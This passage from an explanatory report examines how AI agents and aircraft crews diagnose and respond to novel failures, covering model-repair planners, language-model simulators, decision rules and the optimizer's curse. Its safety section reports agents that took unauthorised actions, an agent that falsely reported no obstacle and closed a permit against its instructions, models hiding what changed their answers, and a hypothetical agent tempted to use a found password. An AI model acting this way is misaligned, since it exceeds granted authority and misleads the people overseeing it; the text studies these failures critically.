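Bernard and colleagues contrast this with traditional flight software, in which the computer follows a programmer's rules without any representation of their purpose. In Rasmussen's terms, such software is rule-based, while Remote Agent came closer to knowledge-based behaviour because it could derive a response from a description of the spacecraft.

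The experiment met all of its objectives despite a couple of software bugs, and it showed that a computer could diagnose faults and replan on board. But the team simulated the faults using scenarios it had prepared, and engineers had written the models for a spacecraft they knew very well. The flight is therefore much weaker evidence that the method would cope with a fault outside those models.

### HYDRA: changing a number in the model

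Around 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA funded SAIL-ON, a programme on AI systems that face unannounced changes in their world. Two planners from that period, HYDRA and RAPid-Learn, revise a model in different ways.

Mohan, Piotrowski, de Kleer and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built HYDRA for three games: balancing a pole on a cart, a version of Angry Birds, and a Minecraft task of crafting a pogo stick. HYDRA's models are written descriptions of what actions and physical processes do, with numbers for quantities such as gravity.

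HYDRA watches for unknown objects and, in Angry Birds, for scores that differ from what a neural network expects. It also simulates its own plan and compares the simulated states with the observed ones:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i \,\lVert \text{observed}_i - \text{predicted}_i \rVert$$

The sum runs over the $n$ states in a run. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later states, where small sensing and rounding errors have had time to build up. A score above a threshold that the designers set by hand suggests that the model is wrong. The threshold is 0.009 for the cart and pole, which they could model almost exactly. For Angry Birds, which is much harder to model, they used a cruder measure with a threshold of 10. It is the error in the bird's predicted maximum height plus 50 points for every pig wrongly predicted dead or alive. To avoid reacting to noise,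 HYDRA waits until this score or the neural network's error has been too high for more than three consecutive games.

It then searches for a repair by raising or lowering one number by a fixed amount, simulating the same plan again and checking whether the result is closer to what happened. It prefers repairs with few changes and stops when the score falls below the threshold. In one example, raising a single quantity by 0.2 three times is enough.

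Suppose gravity in the game becomes weaker and birds fly higher. HYDRA could either lower its value for gravity or raise its value for launch speed. Both repairs would fit the flights equally well and let it aim correctly, because a bird's path depends only on the ratio of gravity to the square of launch speed. But changing the launch speed would leave HYDRA with wrong predictions about other things, such as how fast a dislodged block falls. A repair that explains the failure so far may therefore still mispredict what some options would do.

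HYDRA can also change the order of its tasks. In one level, hitting the lower pig first makes a platform collapse and blocks every shot at the other pig. HYDRA succeeds by reversing the order, without changing any numbers in the model.

HYDRA's designers report that it adapts quickly to certain kinds of change, and a person can read the repair to see what it changed. But the designers choose in advance which numbers HYDRA may alter, and they assume that a failure has a single lasting cause, which excludes one caused by both a full disk and an expired password.

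### RAPid-Learn: learning one missing step

*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) handles changes that can't be expressed by adjusting known quantities. The researchers tested it in a simple grid world based on Minecraft, where an agent has to gather materials and craft a pogo stick. They then changed the rules so that, for example, trees could be broken only with an axe, or the crafting table caught fire and the agent had to spray it with water.

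The agent follows its old plan until an action doesn't have its expected effect. It then uses reinforcement learning to find a replacement for that step alone and returns to the plan. The agent gains 1,000 points for reaching a state from which the planner can finish the task, and loses one point for every ordinary step. It loses 350 points if it gets past the obstacle but has taken an irreversible action that makes the goal unreachable. While exploring, it favours the failed action and any new ones, since the change in the environment probably involves them.

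The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with the faster of two methods that retrained an agent from its earlier skills. "Steps" is the average number of steps the agent needed to adapt, and "success" is the share of later attempts that completed the task.

| Change | RAPid-Learn: steps | Success | Retraining: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees need an axe the agent must fetch | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
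| Table on fire, water must be fetched | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| Axe and fire together, both tools in hand | 4,020 | 97% | 176,000 | 93% |
| Trees yield only scraped planks | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 | 95% | never adapted | – |

RAPid-Learn needed 10 to 44 times fewer steps wherever both methods adapted, because it kept the parts of the plan that still worked. It was less reliable for the scraped planks, although another version with simpler exploration reached 96% there.

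Even 2,350 steps would be far too many on a company's only server. The agent also returned to the starting point after each attempt, so it could fail repeatedly without harm. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions require far more resources. They also assume that the goal stays fixed and that the old model still produces a plan. The method can't react to a harmful change unless the change blocks an action.

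### What has followed

Later researchers have tried to manage with fewer observations. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) try to recognise a change as soon as it matters and to characterise it from the little data available at that point.

Another approach is to have a language model repair the planning model. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked language models to correct flawed planning models, using examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail. The best language model scored 0.87 for how well it recovered the correct model, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a conventional program scored 0.49. But in that setting the repaired models passed only 82% of the example tests on average, and 6% in one domain. It seems sensible to let a language model propose repairs and have ordinary software check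 them against what the agent has observed.

Language-model agents also face rule changes without any written planning model. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks that an agent could solve, identified an assumption behind the solution, and secretly broke it. For example, a folder the agent had written to might become read-only. They kept only tasks that could still be solved.

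On the largest of three test sets, the average success rate of seven language models fell from 84.1% before the change to 53.4% after it. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and Mistral-Large-3 from 64.5% to 23.6%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success after the change. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse after it (61.9% against 74.7%).

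The researchers then told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, which recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. Most of the loss therefore came from agents working with a wrong model, and a smaller part from their being unable to plan with the right one.

Noticing the change didn't ensure that an agent adapted to it either. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker agents more often retried what had failed. GPT-5.5 also created the tasks, confirmed that they were solvable and judged the runs, so its scores may be inflated, but that doesn't explain the large differences among the other models.

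More reasoning helped some agents. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its low reasoning setting to 61.9% at high. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium and scored about four percentage points lower at high.

### Language models as simulators

Few organisations have a formal model of their servers, but a language model can predict in words what a command would print or how a web page would change. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) names several systems, including WebDreamer, that use such predictions to help an agent plan on the web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a single language model that simulates seven kinds of environment. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the case for such models is strongest where real actions are expensive.

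An agent can use the simulator to compare the predicted results of several options before choosing one, or only to screen an action it has already proposed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that the computation required grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With five possible actions at each step, looking two steps ahead means examining 25 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means examining nearly ten million. Errors also accumulate, which is another reason to keep predictions short.

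Recent findings on accuracy are discouraging for novel failures. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that language models simulate situations outside their recorded data poorly. Their errors accumulate over several steps, and they misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took. Models trained further on the task did far better at this once the researchers told them what the other participants would do.

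The same work tested whether simulation helps an agent act, using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. The agent succeeded if it held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. When it didn't know its opponents' moves, its plans succeeded more often in the language model's simulation than in the real game. Using simulation to choose among candidate moves helped mainly when the agent knew what all the other players would do. The server agent has a similar problem, because customers keep ordering and an administrator may be working on the same fault.

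*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a machine-learning program will print before it runs. The model's training data includes failed runs because a simulator trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, where a prediction would be most useful. Adding failures helps with known types of bug, but a novel failure is by definition missing from the data.

Some newer systems correct the simulator with real results. In *WMLLM* (2026), an agent has to predict the outcome of a proposed solution before trying it, and training penalizes its prediction error. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), the system tries a few of the proposals the simulator rates highest and adds the real outcomes to the records the simulator uses for its next predictions. This method needs no retraining, so an agent could use it during a failure.

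### When to test instead

Simulation can only work out the consequences of what is in the model. Suppose the payment agent believes that 5% of payments that time out have actually gone through. If it simulated a retry a thousand times, it would get about fifty double payments, because it assumed the 5% rate. If the timeout has a new cause, that rate may be badly wrong, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

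A test action can. Suppose that undoing a double payment costs 2,000 dollars in fees and staff time, and that leaving an unpaid bill until tomorrow costs 300. At 5%, a retry costs

$$0.05 \times 2000 = 100$$

dollars on average, and waiting costs $0.95 \times 300 = 285$. The agent retries. If the true figure is 50%, the retry costs 1,000 dollars on average and waiting only 150, so the agent has made the wrong choice. But if it first reads the supplier's account, which takes a minute and changes nothing, it can retry only when the payment is missing. Provided that the account is up to date, the cost is close to zero whatever the true percentage.

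A test is worth the expected loss from the agent's best choice without it, minus the expected loss from its best choices once it knows the result, minus the loss from running the test. A test is worthless if the agent would do the same thing whatever the result. It must also distinguish between the explanations. In the invoice example, the agent would learn little from sending another invoice, because a second bill at the wrong rate fits both diagnoses. Asking the rate service for today's rate would separate them, since 1.10 would point to the invoicing program and 1.20 to the other two components. Repeating a failed command, as the weaker agents did in the experiments by Singh and colleagues, is usually as uninformative as sending another invoice.

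The captain of flight 232 ran a good test when he reduced thrust on one engine, because he could have restored the thrust if the wings hadn't levelled. But the aircraft responded slowly to thrust, so a crew that judged a test after five seconds, or made a second change before the first had taken effect, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. An agent should estimate before a test how long the result will take to appear.

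Simulation is the better choice when any real test could do lasting damage, or when the failure hasn't invalidated the parts of the agent's model that the prediction relies on. The server agent can calculate that copying 300 gigabytes at 10 gigabytes a minute takes half an hour, but it needs an experiment to find out whether the link still runs at that speed. Copying one gigabyte takes six seconds at full speed and 15 if the link has slowed to 4 gigabytes a minute, and the agent can delete the copy afterwards.

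Sometimes an agent has to act before any safe test can show which diagnosis is correct. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) is about choosing a useful route while several repairs of the model are still possible. A simple way is to predict each option's result under every remaining diagnosis and prefer an option that is acceptable under all of them. In the invoice example, pausing both the invoices and new orders for ten minutes is safe whichever component is at fault.

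## Comparing options when the system scores its own proposals

An agent that has predicted the result of each option still needs a rule for choosing an option. FOR-DEC leaves this choice to the crew's judgement. Software can apply an exact rule. But in a novel failure, the agent has usually invented the options, predicted their results and scored them itself, so nobody else has checked the numbers the rule uses.

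### Three rules for choosing

Suppose an agent managing a company's storage sees write errors it can't explain. They may be harmless, for instance because a faulty counter reports errors that never happened, or corruption may be spreading through the stored files. The agent can continue as before, switch to the backup system (which may already have copied some damaged files), or freeze all writes and ask an administrator. The table gives the loss in each case, in thousands of dollars.

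| Option | Errors are harmless | Corruption is spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 |
| Switch to the backup system | 5 | 60 |
| Freeze writes and ask | 10 | 12 |

An option's expected loss is the average of its possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that corruption is spreading, the expected losses are

$$\text{continue: } 100p \qquad \text{switch: } 5 + 55p \qquad \text{freeze: } 10 + 2p$$

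Freezing has a lower expected loss than switching when $p$ exceeds $5/53$, or about 0.094, and a lower expected loss than continuing when $p$ exceeds $10/98$, or about 0.102. So freezing is the best option when $p$ is above about 0.10, continuing is the best below that, and switching is never the best. The agent needs only some confidence about whether $p is above or below 0.10, which helps in a novel failure, where an exact figure would be a guess.

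The worst-case rule compares only the largest loss of each option (100, 60 and 12) and picks the smallest, so it also chooses freezing. Because it ignores $p$, it would still choose freezing if the chance of corruption were one in a thousand, when continuing would lose 0.1 on average and freezing about 10. An agent that applied the rule to every odd reading would keep the storage frozen much of the time.

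Minimax regret is a less extreme rule that picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option in the same case. If the errors are harmless, the three options have regrets of 0, 5 and 10. If corruption is spreading, the regrets are 88, 48 and 0. The rule again picks freezing, whose largest regret is 10.

The three rules can select different options. If the errors appear at night and nobody will answer for hours, freezing would lose 30 in the harmless case and 32 in the other. The worst-case rule still selects freezing, because its largest loss is 32, against 60 for switching to the backup. Minimax regret now selects switching, because its largest regret is 28, against 30 for freezing and 68 for continuing. Switching also has the lowest expected loss at $p = 0.3$.

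An example from aviation has the same difficulty. In *Data pre-processing for optimization of collaborative decision-making by aviation specialists*, Shmelova, Sikirda and Yatsko (2024) apply several such rules to a Boeing 737 that loses an engine between Lviv and Kharkiv. The pilot's table gives four airports scores of up to 10 on eleven factors, including fuel, runway and weather. The worst-case rule picks Kharkiv, whose lowest score is 5, while a plain average picks Boryspil. Shmelova and colleagues also name Kharkiv for minimax regret, but their printed figures are the gaps between each airport's own highest and lowest scores. Under the usual definition of minimax regret, the same table favours Dnipro, which is at most 4 points behind the best airport on any factor.

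Part of the disagreement comes from using the rules on a problem they don't fit. Only one column of the storage table can be true, but an airport's eleven features all apply at once. Boryspil fails the worst-case rule because of its heavy air traffic, even though controllers can usually move other traffic away from an aircraft in distress.

For most decisions, it seems sensible to compare options by expected loss and check whether the best option changes over the plausible range of $p$. If it doesn't, the agent can stop refining its estimate of $p$. If it does, the agent should look for a safe test or ask somebody, and the worst-case rule is reasonable when one of the outcomes would be intolerable.

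### What a missing option costs

If the storage agent had never thought of freezing writes, it would switch at $p = 0.3$, because switching has an expected loss of 21.5 and continuing has an expected loss of 30. Freezing has an expected loss of 10.6, so the agent would accept about twice the loss it needed to, even though it correctly compared the options it had considered.

The calculation doesn't reveal this, and minimax regret makes the shorter list look safer. The largest regret for switching was 48 when freezing was on the list. Without freezing, switching is the best available option if corruption is spreading, so its largest regret falls to 5. An agent that reported this number would seem to have made a comfortable decision. Regret compares an option only with the others on the list, so it can't show that a better option is missing. The agent has to address this earlier, when it widens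 its list.

### Ranking known airports

Comparing options is easier when somebody has supplied them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which helped develop FOR-DEC, has built a prototype assistant for pilots who must divert to another airport. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, 2025) describes how it ranks airports by five equally weighted criteria: runway remaining after stopping, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds.

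The ranking uses a method called TOPSIS (Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution). It puts the criteria on a common scale and multiplies each by its weight. It then constructs an imaginary ideal option with the best value found on every criterion, and an imaginary worst option with the worst values. Each real option gets the score

$$C_i = \frac{d_i^-}{d_i^+ + d_i^-}$$

where $d_i^+$ is its distance from the ideal option and $d_i^-$ its distance from the worst one. A score of 1 means that the option is ideal on every criterion.

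Suppose a pilot compares airports only on fuel and wind, both scored so that higher is better. The table shows the scores for two airports, and then what happens when the pilot adds a third.

| Airport | Fuel | Wind | TOPSIS score, A and B only | TOPSIS score, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| B | 5 | 6.5 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| C | 7 | 0 | – | 0.23 |

Airport C has terrible wind and nobody would choose it, yet adding it moves B ahead of A. C makes the imaginary worst airport much worse on wind, which gives B more credit for being good on wind. Under expected loss or the worst-case rule, adding an option can't reorder the others, because each option is scored without reference to the rest. With TOPSIS, an agent that invents its own options could change the winner by adding a bad one.

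A weighted ranking also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, which is wrong for hard limits. In one of DLR's test scenarios, the rudder jams and the aircraft can't land safely in a crosswind above 15 knots. A runway with a 20-knot crosswind is then unacceptable, however much fuel the aircraft has. The prototype handles this by marking unsuitable runways in red and letting the pilot filter airports before comparing them.

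Fourteen pilots evaluated the prototype by video link, without operating it. Paul and colleagues presented two scenarios, the jammed rudder and the loss of one of three hydraulic systems, neither of which required an immediate landing. Eleven pilots rated the prototype's support favourably in the hydraulic scenario. But 13 of the 14 said that its filters didn't cover everything an airline needs, and suggested additions such as maintenance and medical care. A supplied list of criteria can therefore have gaps too. The study collected opinions and didn't measure whether the pilots chose better airports.

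The prototype calculates landing distances using handbook methods for known failures, so it would have been little help to the crew of flight 232.

### A language model with a fixed menu

In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) describe a system they built to restore electricity after an outage. Ordinary software first works out which actions the current state of the grid permits. There are four kinds of action: reconnecting customers, repairing a line, closing a switch and starting a generator. The software then shortlists some of the permitted actions, and a language model combines only those into four to six plans.

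The software simulates every plan on a copy of the grid and calculates whether voltages and line loads stay within limits. A second language-model call picks a plan from these results. The system carries out only the first action of that plan, checks the grid again and replans.

If the second call returns something unusable, such as the number of a plan that doesn't exist, a fixed formula chooses instead. It adds points for restored load and critical customers and subtracts points for violated limits. In a reliability check on the largest grid, every answer had the right format and the formula was never needed. The formula guards only against malformed answers, so a poor choice in the correct format would still be accepted.

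In 25 test outages per grid, the system restored more priority-weighted load than a conventional search program on all three grids, by margins of 3% to 31%. It also did better than a version in which one language-model call did all the planning and choosing. Chowdhury and Li attribute this to the division of labour, but the divided system also used nearly four times as much text, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain.

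The menu makes the system much safer to run, because the language model can't give an order to close a switch that doesn't exist. Its instructions also forbid inventing actions. But the system can't suggest anything that isn't on the menu, such as borrowing a mobile generator from the next town. And if a novel failure has made the software's picture of the grid wrong, the menu will be wrong too.

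When an agent invents its options, nobody has confirmed that they are feasible or permitted, and their predicted results are usually less certain. A good compromise is to let a language model propose freely, then have ordinary software check each proposal as strictly as this system checks its plans.

### Keeping the rule outside the model

*DeLLMa* (2024) was an early attempt to make a language model follow formal decision theory. The user has to supply a goal and a list of actions. The model then lists the unknown quantities that matter, forecasts their values and scores each action in each case, and the method picks the action with the highest expected score. This is the storage calculation with benefits in place of losses.

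In later work, the language model no longer makes the final choice in its text. In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) has the model estimate the relevant quantities, while an explicit rule picks the best permitted action. Sun cites similar papers from 2026, including one in which Papamarkou and colleagues argue that the part of an agent that controls its actions should make decisions consistent with Bayesian probability.

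In one of Sun's experiments, a small language model had to book a meeting from a request with up to four missing details, and could either ask a question or go ahead. With four details missing, the model succeeded in 10% of runs when it made this choice within its own text, and in all runs when an explicit rule made it ask whenever a detail was missing. An agent that only retried after each failure never succeeded when anything was missing.

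Separating the steps also makes errors easier to find. When a second model did worse than expected when one detail was missing, Sun could see that the model had identified the right detail and the rule had correctly led it to ask a question, but it asked about something it already knew. Restricting questions to missing details raised success from 75% to 100%.

The experiments were small, with ten runs per scenario, and the designer knew in advance which four details a meeting needs. In a novel failure, nobody has a list of the facts the agent needs, so deciding whether it has enough information is much harder.

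### The optimizer's curse

An exact decision rule can't correct errors in the scores. Even if those errors are random and average zero, choosing the option with the best score favours options whose errors make them look better than they are. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the storage agent has four options, each with a true loss of 30, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate will average about 19.7, because the lowest of four such draws is on average about 1.03 standard deviations below the mean. With ten options, that distance grows to 1.54 standard deviations, according to a table in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, and the lowest estimate averages 14.6. The longer list would therefore appear to the agent to contain a better option, even though all ten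 are equally good.

The winner is overrated less when the options differ in true value. For three options of equal value, the winner is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, this falls to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small.

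Despite the curse, a longer list still leads to a better choice, though the winner's score rises faster than its true value. If the options' true values vary as much as the scoring errors do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real on average. The best-scoring of four options is then better than an average option by 0.73 standard deviations of the error, and the best-scoring of ten by 1.09.

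The standard correction moves each score towards what the agent would have expected before scoring the option:

$$\hat v = m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(V - m)$$

Here $V$ is the score, $m$ is the average true value of options of this kind, $s$ is the standard deviation of those true values, and $e$ is the standard deviation of the score's error. The formula assumes normal distributions and independent errors.

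Suppose repairs of a certain kind prevent 50,000 dollars of damage on average, with a standard deviation of 10,000. The agent scores a familiar repair at 60,000 with an error of 5,000, and an improvised one at 65,000 with an error of 20,000. The fraction is 0.8 for the familiar repair and 0.2 for the improvised one, so the corrected scores are 58,000 and 53,000, and the familiar repair is the better choice despite its lower original score.

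If every score is equally uncertain, the correction lowers expectations without changing the order of the options. It matters most when an agent compares its own new proposals with well-understood options, which is common in a novel failure.

The hard part is choosing $m$ and $s$. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that recommends the correction, objected that it isn't obvious what to expect beforehand. An agent facing a novel failure has no record of similar options to average, but it can still apply the idea roughly by discounting an option more heavily the more it depends on untested assumptions.

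### What happens when a model keeps its best-scoring idea

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 other questions. The scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

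Most rewrites performed worse than the version they were meant to replace. After the first round, only 4% to 39% were improvements, depending on the setting. A correction like the one above brought the estimate of the winners' average advantage within 0.6 points of the true value, compared with an error of 5 points without it. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but none reliably produced better instructions over a whole run than keeping the best scorer. The correction seems to give an agent a more accurate estimate of how good its choice is, but not necessarily a better choice.

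A model that is accurate on average across all options can still overestimate the one it selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that researchers often defend the predicted gains from a chosen policy by pointing out that their model is accurate or well calibrated, but that neither property rules out a false gain.

The most direct remedy is to score the winning proposal again using information that wasn't used to choose it. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A storage agent could ask a different model to predict the winning proposal's results from the raw logs. Asking the same model with the same summary of the facts would probably reproduce the original mistake.

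When options depend on the same false assumption, their scores are all wrong by a similar amount, so the agent may rank them correctly among themselves while overrating all of them. Correcting for random error will not reveal this.

### Bias in the scores

Language models also make systematic errors when they judge text, such as preferring their own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with verifiable answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models often favoured their own answers because those answers were right, but when they were wrong, they were especially likely to prefer their own answers. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced the bias.

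If an agent wrote every option on its list, this preference may not affect the ranking much. It matters when one of the options came from an administrator, a manual or another model.

The order of the options can also affect the comparison. In *Judging the Judges*, Lin Shi and colleagues found that language models favour answers in certain positions. The size of this bias differs between models and tasks, and depends strongly on the difference in quality between the answers. The bias does little harm if two options are equally good, but is more serious if they only look equal to the model.

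A model's explanation may not reveal either bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, added hints to test questions. They report in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. But the result is a good reason not to treat a well-written comparison as evidence of how the agent chose. An agent could use its table of risks and benefits to justify a choice it had already made, as some crews do with FOR-DEC.

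Three checks are cheap enough to use during a failure:

- **Reorder the options.** The agent repeats the comparison with the list in a different order. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five runs are enough to put each option first once. If the winner changes, the agent should treat the leading options as tied and prefer the one that is easiest to undo.
- **Score them separately.** The agent scores each option in a fresh session that doesn't contain the others or mention who proposed it. Scores from separate sessions may not use the same scale, so it helps to ask for quantities such as dollars lost or minutes of downtime.
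- **Fix the criteria first.** The agent writes down what counts as a loss, and how much, before it thinks of any options. Otherwise it can adjust the weights until its favourite wins. If it later discovers a criterion it had forgotten, it should add it openly and score every option again.

These checks find inconsistent scores but not scores that are consistent but wrong, for example because the agent mistakenly believes the backup system is healthy. To find that error, the agent has to test the backup system.

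### Options outside the agent's authority

Suppose the storage agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. It could use the password to copy all the files to an outside account, with an estimated loss of 3 if the errors are harmless and 4 if they aren't. This option ranks first under all three decision rules. It still ranks first if a penalty of 5 for breaking the agent's rules raises the losses to 8 and 9.

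A larger penalty would stop this particular option, but a large enough estimated benefit would outweigh any penalty. The optimizer's curse increases this risk, because each forbidden option on the list is another chance for the agent to overestimate its value. An agent is also likely to misjudge the harm from actions it was never meant to take, such as the legal consequences of moving customers' files. The storage agent should therefore remove options outside its authority before it ranks the rest, just as a pilot rules out runways with too much crosswind.

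Anthropic and OpenAI give their models related guidance. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions when it works autonomously, because its mistakes can spread further. It says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Anthropic also wants Claude to be careful about concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply, and would rather the model report that it can't do a task than get around a safeguard. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to stay within an agreed scope and limit side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse. When the user's wishes are unclear, the model has to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against those of asking.

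Agents given guidance won't necessarily follow it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents improvised in ways nobody had authorised. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated scenarios, where a second model played a user who pressed the agent to go ahead. On average, language-model judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe. This figure covers several kinds of failure, including misunderstood instructions, and some of the agents used models that were already old.

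In one scenario about a building permit, a summary listed every inspection as passed, but the source records showed that the fire inspection still had to be repeated. Although the agent had read the records and had been instructed not to finalise the permit, it wrote that it had found no obstacle and closed the permit under pressure from the user.

Jia and colleagues also compared instructions that told the agents they were trusted to operate independently with instructions that strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations. The prohibition reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories but didn't eliminate it. Withholding the permission itself is more reliable, because the storage agent's account then can't copy files to an outside address, whatever the agent decides.

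If only an administrator may switch to the backup system, the agent can replace "switch" in its ranking with "ask for permission to switch" and include the expected delay in the loss. It can also tell the administrator about a promising option that it removed from the ranking because it was forbidden, since the administrator may be able to authorise it.

When nobody foresaw a failure, it may be unclear whether an action is permitted. The agent should then ask, and treat the action as forbidden until it gets an answer. Some failures will therefore do damage that an unauthorised action would have prevented. US regulations give human pilots more freedom, allowing a captain to break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. But regulators gave captains that authority deliberately, and captains can be held accountable for how they use it. An agent shouldn't assume it has similar powers just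 because a situation seems urgent. A company that wants its agent to act in emergencies can grant it specific powers beforehand, such as permission to freeze writes for up to an hour.

### Carrying out the decision and checking it

At the execution step of FOR-DEC, the storage agent freezes writes, confirms that they have stopped, and then sends the administrator the error logs and the options it considered. If the freeze fails halfway, some programs may still be writing, so the agent has to check every program before relying on the freeze.

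For the Check step, the agent should decide before it acts which observation would reverse the decision, because afterwards it can interpret almost any result as a sign that the plan is working. For example, the Hapag-Lloyd crew could have chosen a fuel level at which they would abandon Vienna and land at the nearest suitable airport.

The agent can often calculate such a limit from the comparison it has already made. Suppose it puts the probability of spreading corruption at 0.3 and freezes writes. It then scans a sample of files. If corruption is spreading, the scan has a 90% chance of finding a damaged file, and if the errors are harmless, it finds none. By Bayes' rule, a clean scan lowers the probability to

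$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 1} \approx 0.04$$

This is below the threshold of about 0.10, so the agent can allow writes again, as long as future losses still roughly match the table. With a weaker scan that finds damage only 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.11, so writes should stay frozen. Two independent clean scans of this kind would be enough, but scanning the same files twice would add nothing.

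The agent also needs a limit for the opposite case, where new damage appears while writes are frozen. Writing then isn't the cause, and the freeze won't protect the files. The agent has to return to the facts and look for another explanation, such as a failing disk.

Each limit needs a deadline, because some failures produce no signal. If the administrator hasn't replied within 20 minutes, the agent might call a second person, whom the plan should name. The agent should also store its limits outside its working notes, so that a monitoring program can send an alert even if the agent has moved on to another task or is relying too heavily on its first explanation.

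The optimizer's curse makes some shortfall normal, so a result slightly worse than predicted is not a good reason to reverse course. The agent should use the corrected estimate to set its threshold for reversing. If it judged a repair against an uncorrected estimate of $65,000 in prevented damage when the corrected figure was $53,000, it might abandon the repair even though it was working as well as could reasonably be expected.

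## Training people and AI agents for the unexpected

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, and developers can put an AI agent through simulated failures before they deploy it. Practice usually improves the response to a failure that recurs in the same form. It helps with a novel failure only if some of what the pilot or agent learned still applies.

### Rehearsed emergencies

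In 2013 Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published a test of how well airline training carries over to unfamiliar situations. Eighteen Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, flew three emergencies in a simulator: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The emergencies sometimes came as they do in training and sometimes in ways the pilots weren't used to.

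All eighteen pilots responded correctly when the emergency matched their training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When it didn't, they often struggled or made critical errors. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* adds that they took longer to respond to surprising events. Some never recognised what was happening.

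The pilots knew the correct responses, so their main difficulty was recognising when to use them. Geven argued that people have to learn this skill by practising with the many forms an emergency can take. The experiment may overstate the difficulty somewhat, because an assistant sat in the other pilot's seat and did only what the participant asked. A real colleague might have spotted the problem first.

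Schroeder and colleagues found a similar effect in 2014. They trained pilots to recover from stalls until all were proficient. They then told the pilots to expect some manual flying late in an approach, but stalled the aircraft much earlier with a strong tailwind. Only 22% used the correct recovery procedure, which begins with lowering the nose. On a real flight in 2009, the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during a stall and crashed in New York State. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* gives this accident as an example of misjudgement after an unexpected event.

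Pilots have training and procedures for stalls and engine failures, so these aren't novel failures. But if unfamiliar circumstances can keep pilots from recognizing a failure they have practised for years, predictable drills are unlikely to prepare them for one that nobody has described.

### Unpredictable and varied practice

*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) discusses two remedies: making training less predictable, and teaching pilots a short routine for the first moments after a surprise. Annemarie Landman's group at Delft University of Technology and the research organisation TNO has tested both.

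The group first measured the effect of surprise in 2017, when they compared expected with unexpected stalls in an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Only about three quarters followed the standard recovery procedure when the stall surprised them, though they recovered without losing much height. The experimenters had distracted the pilots just before the unexpected stall, so distraction may explain part of the result.

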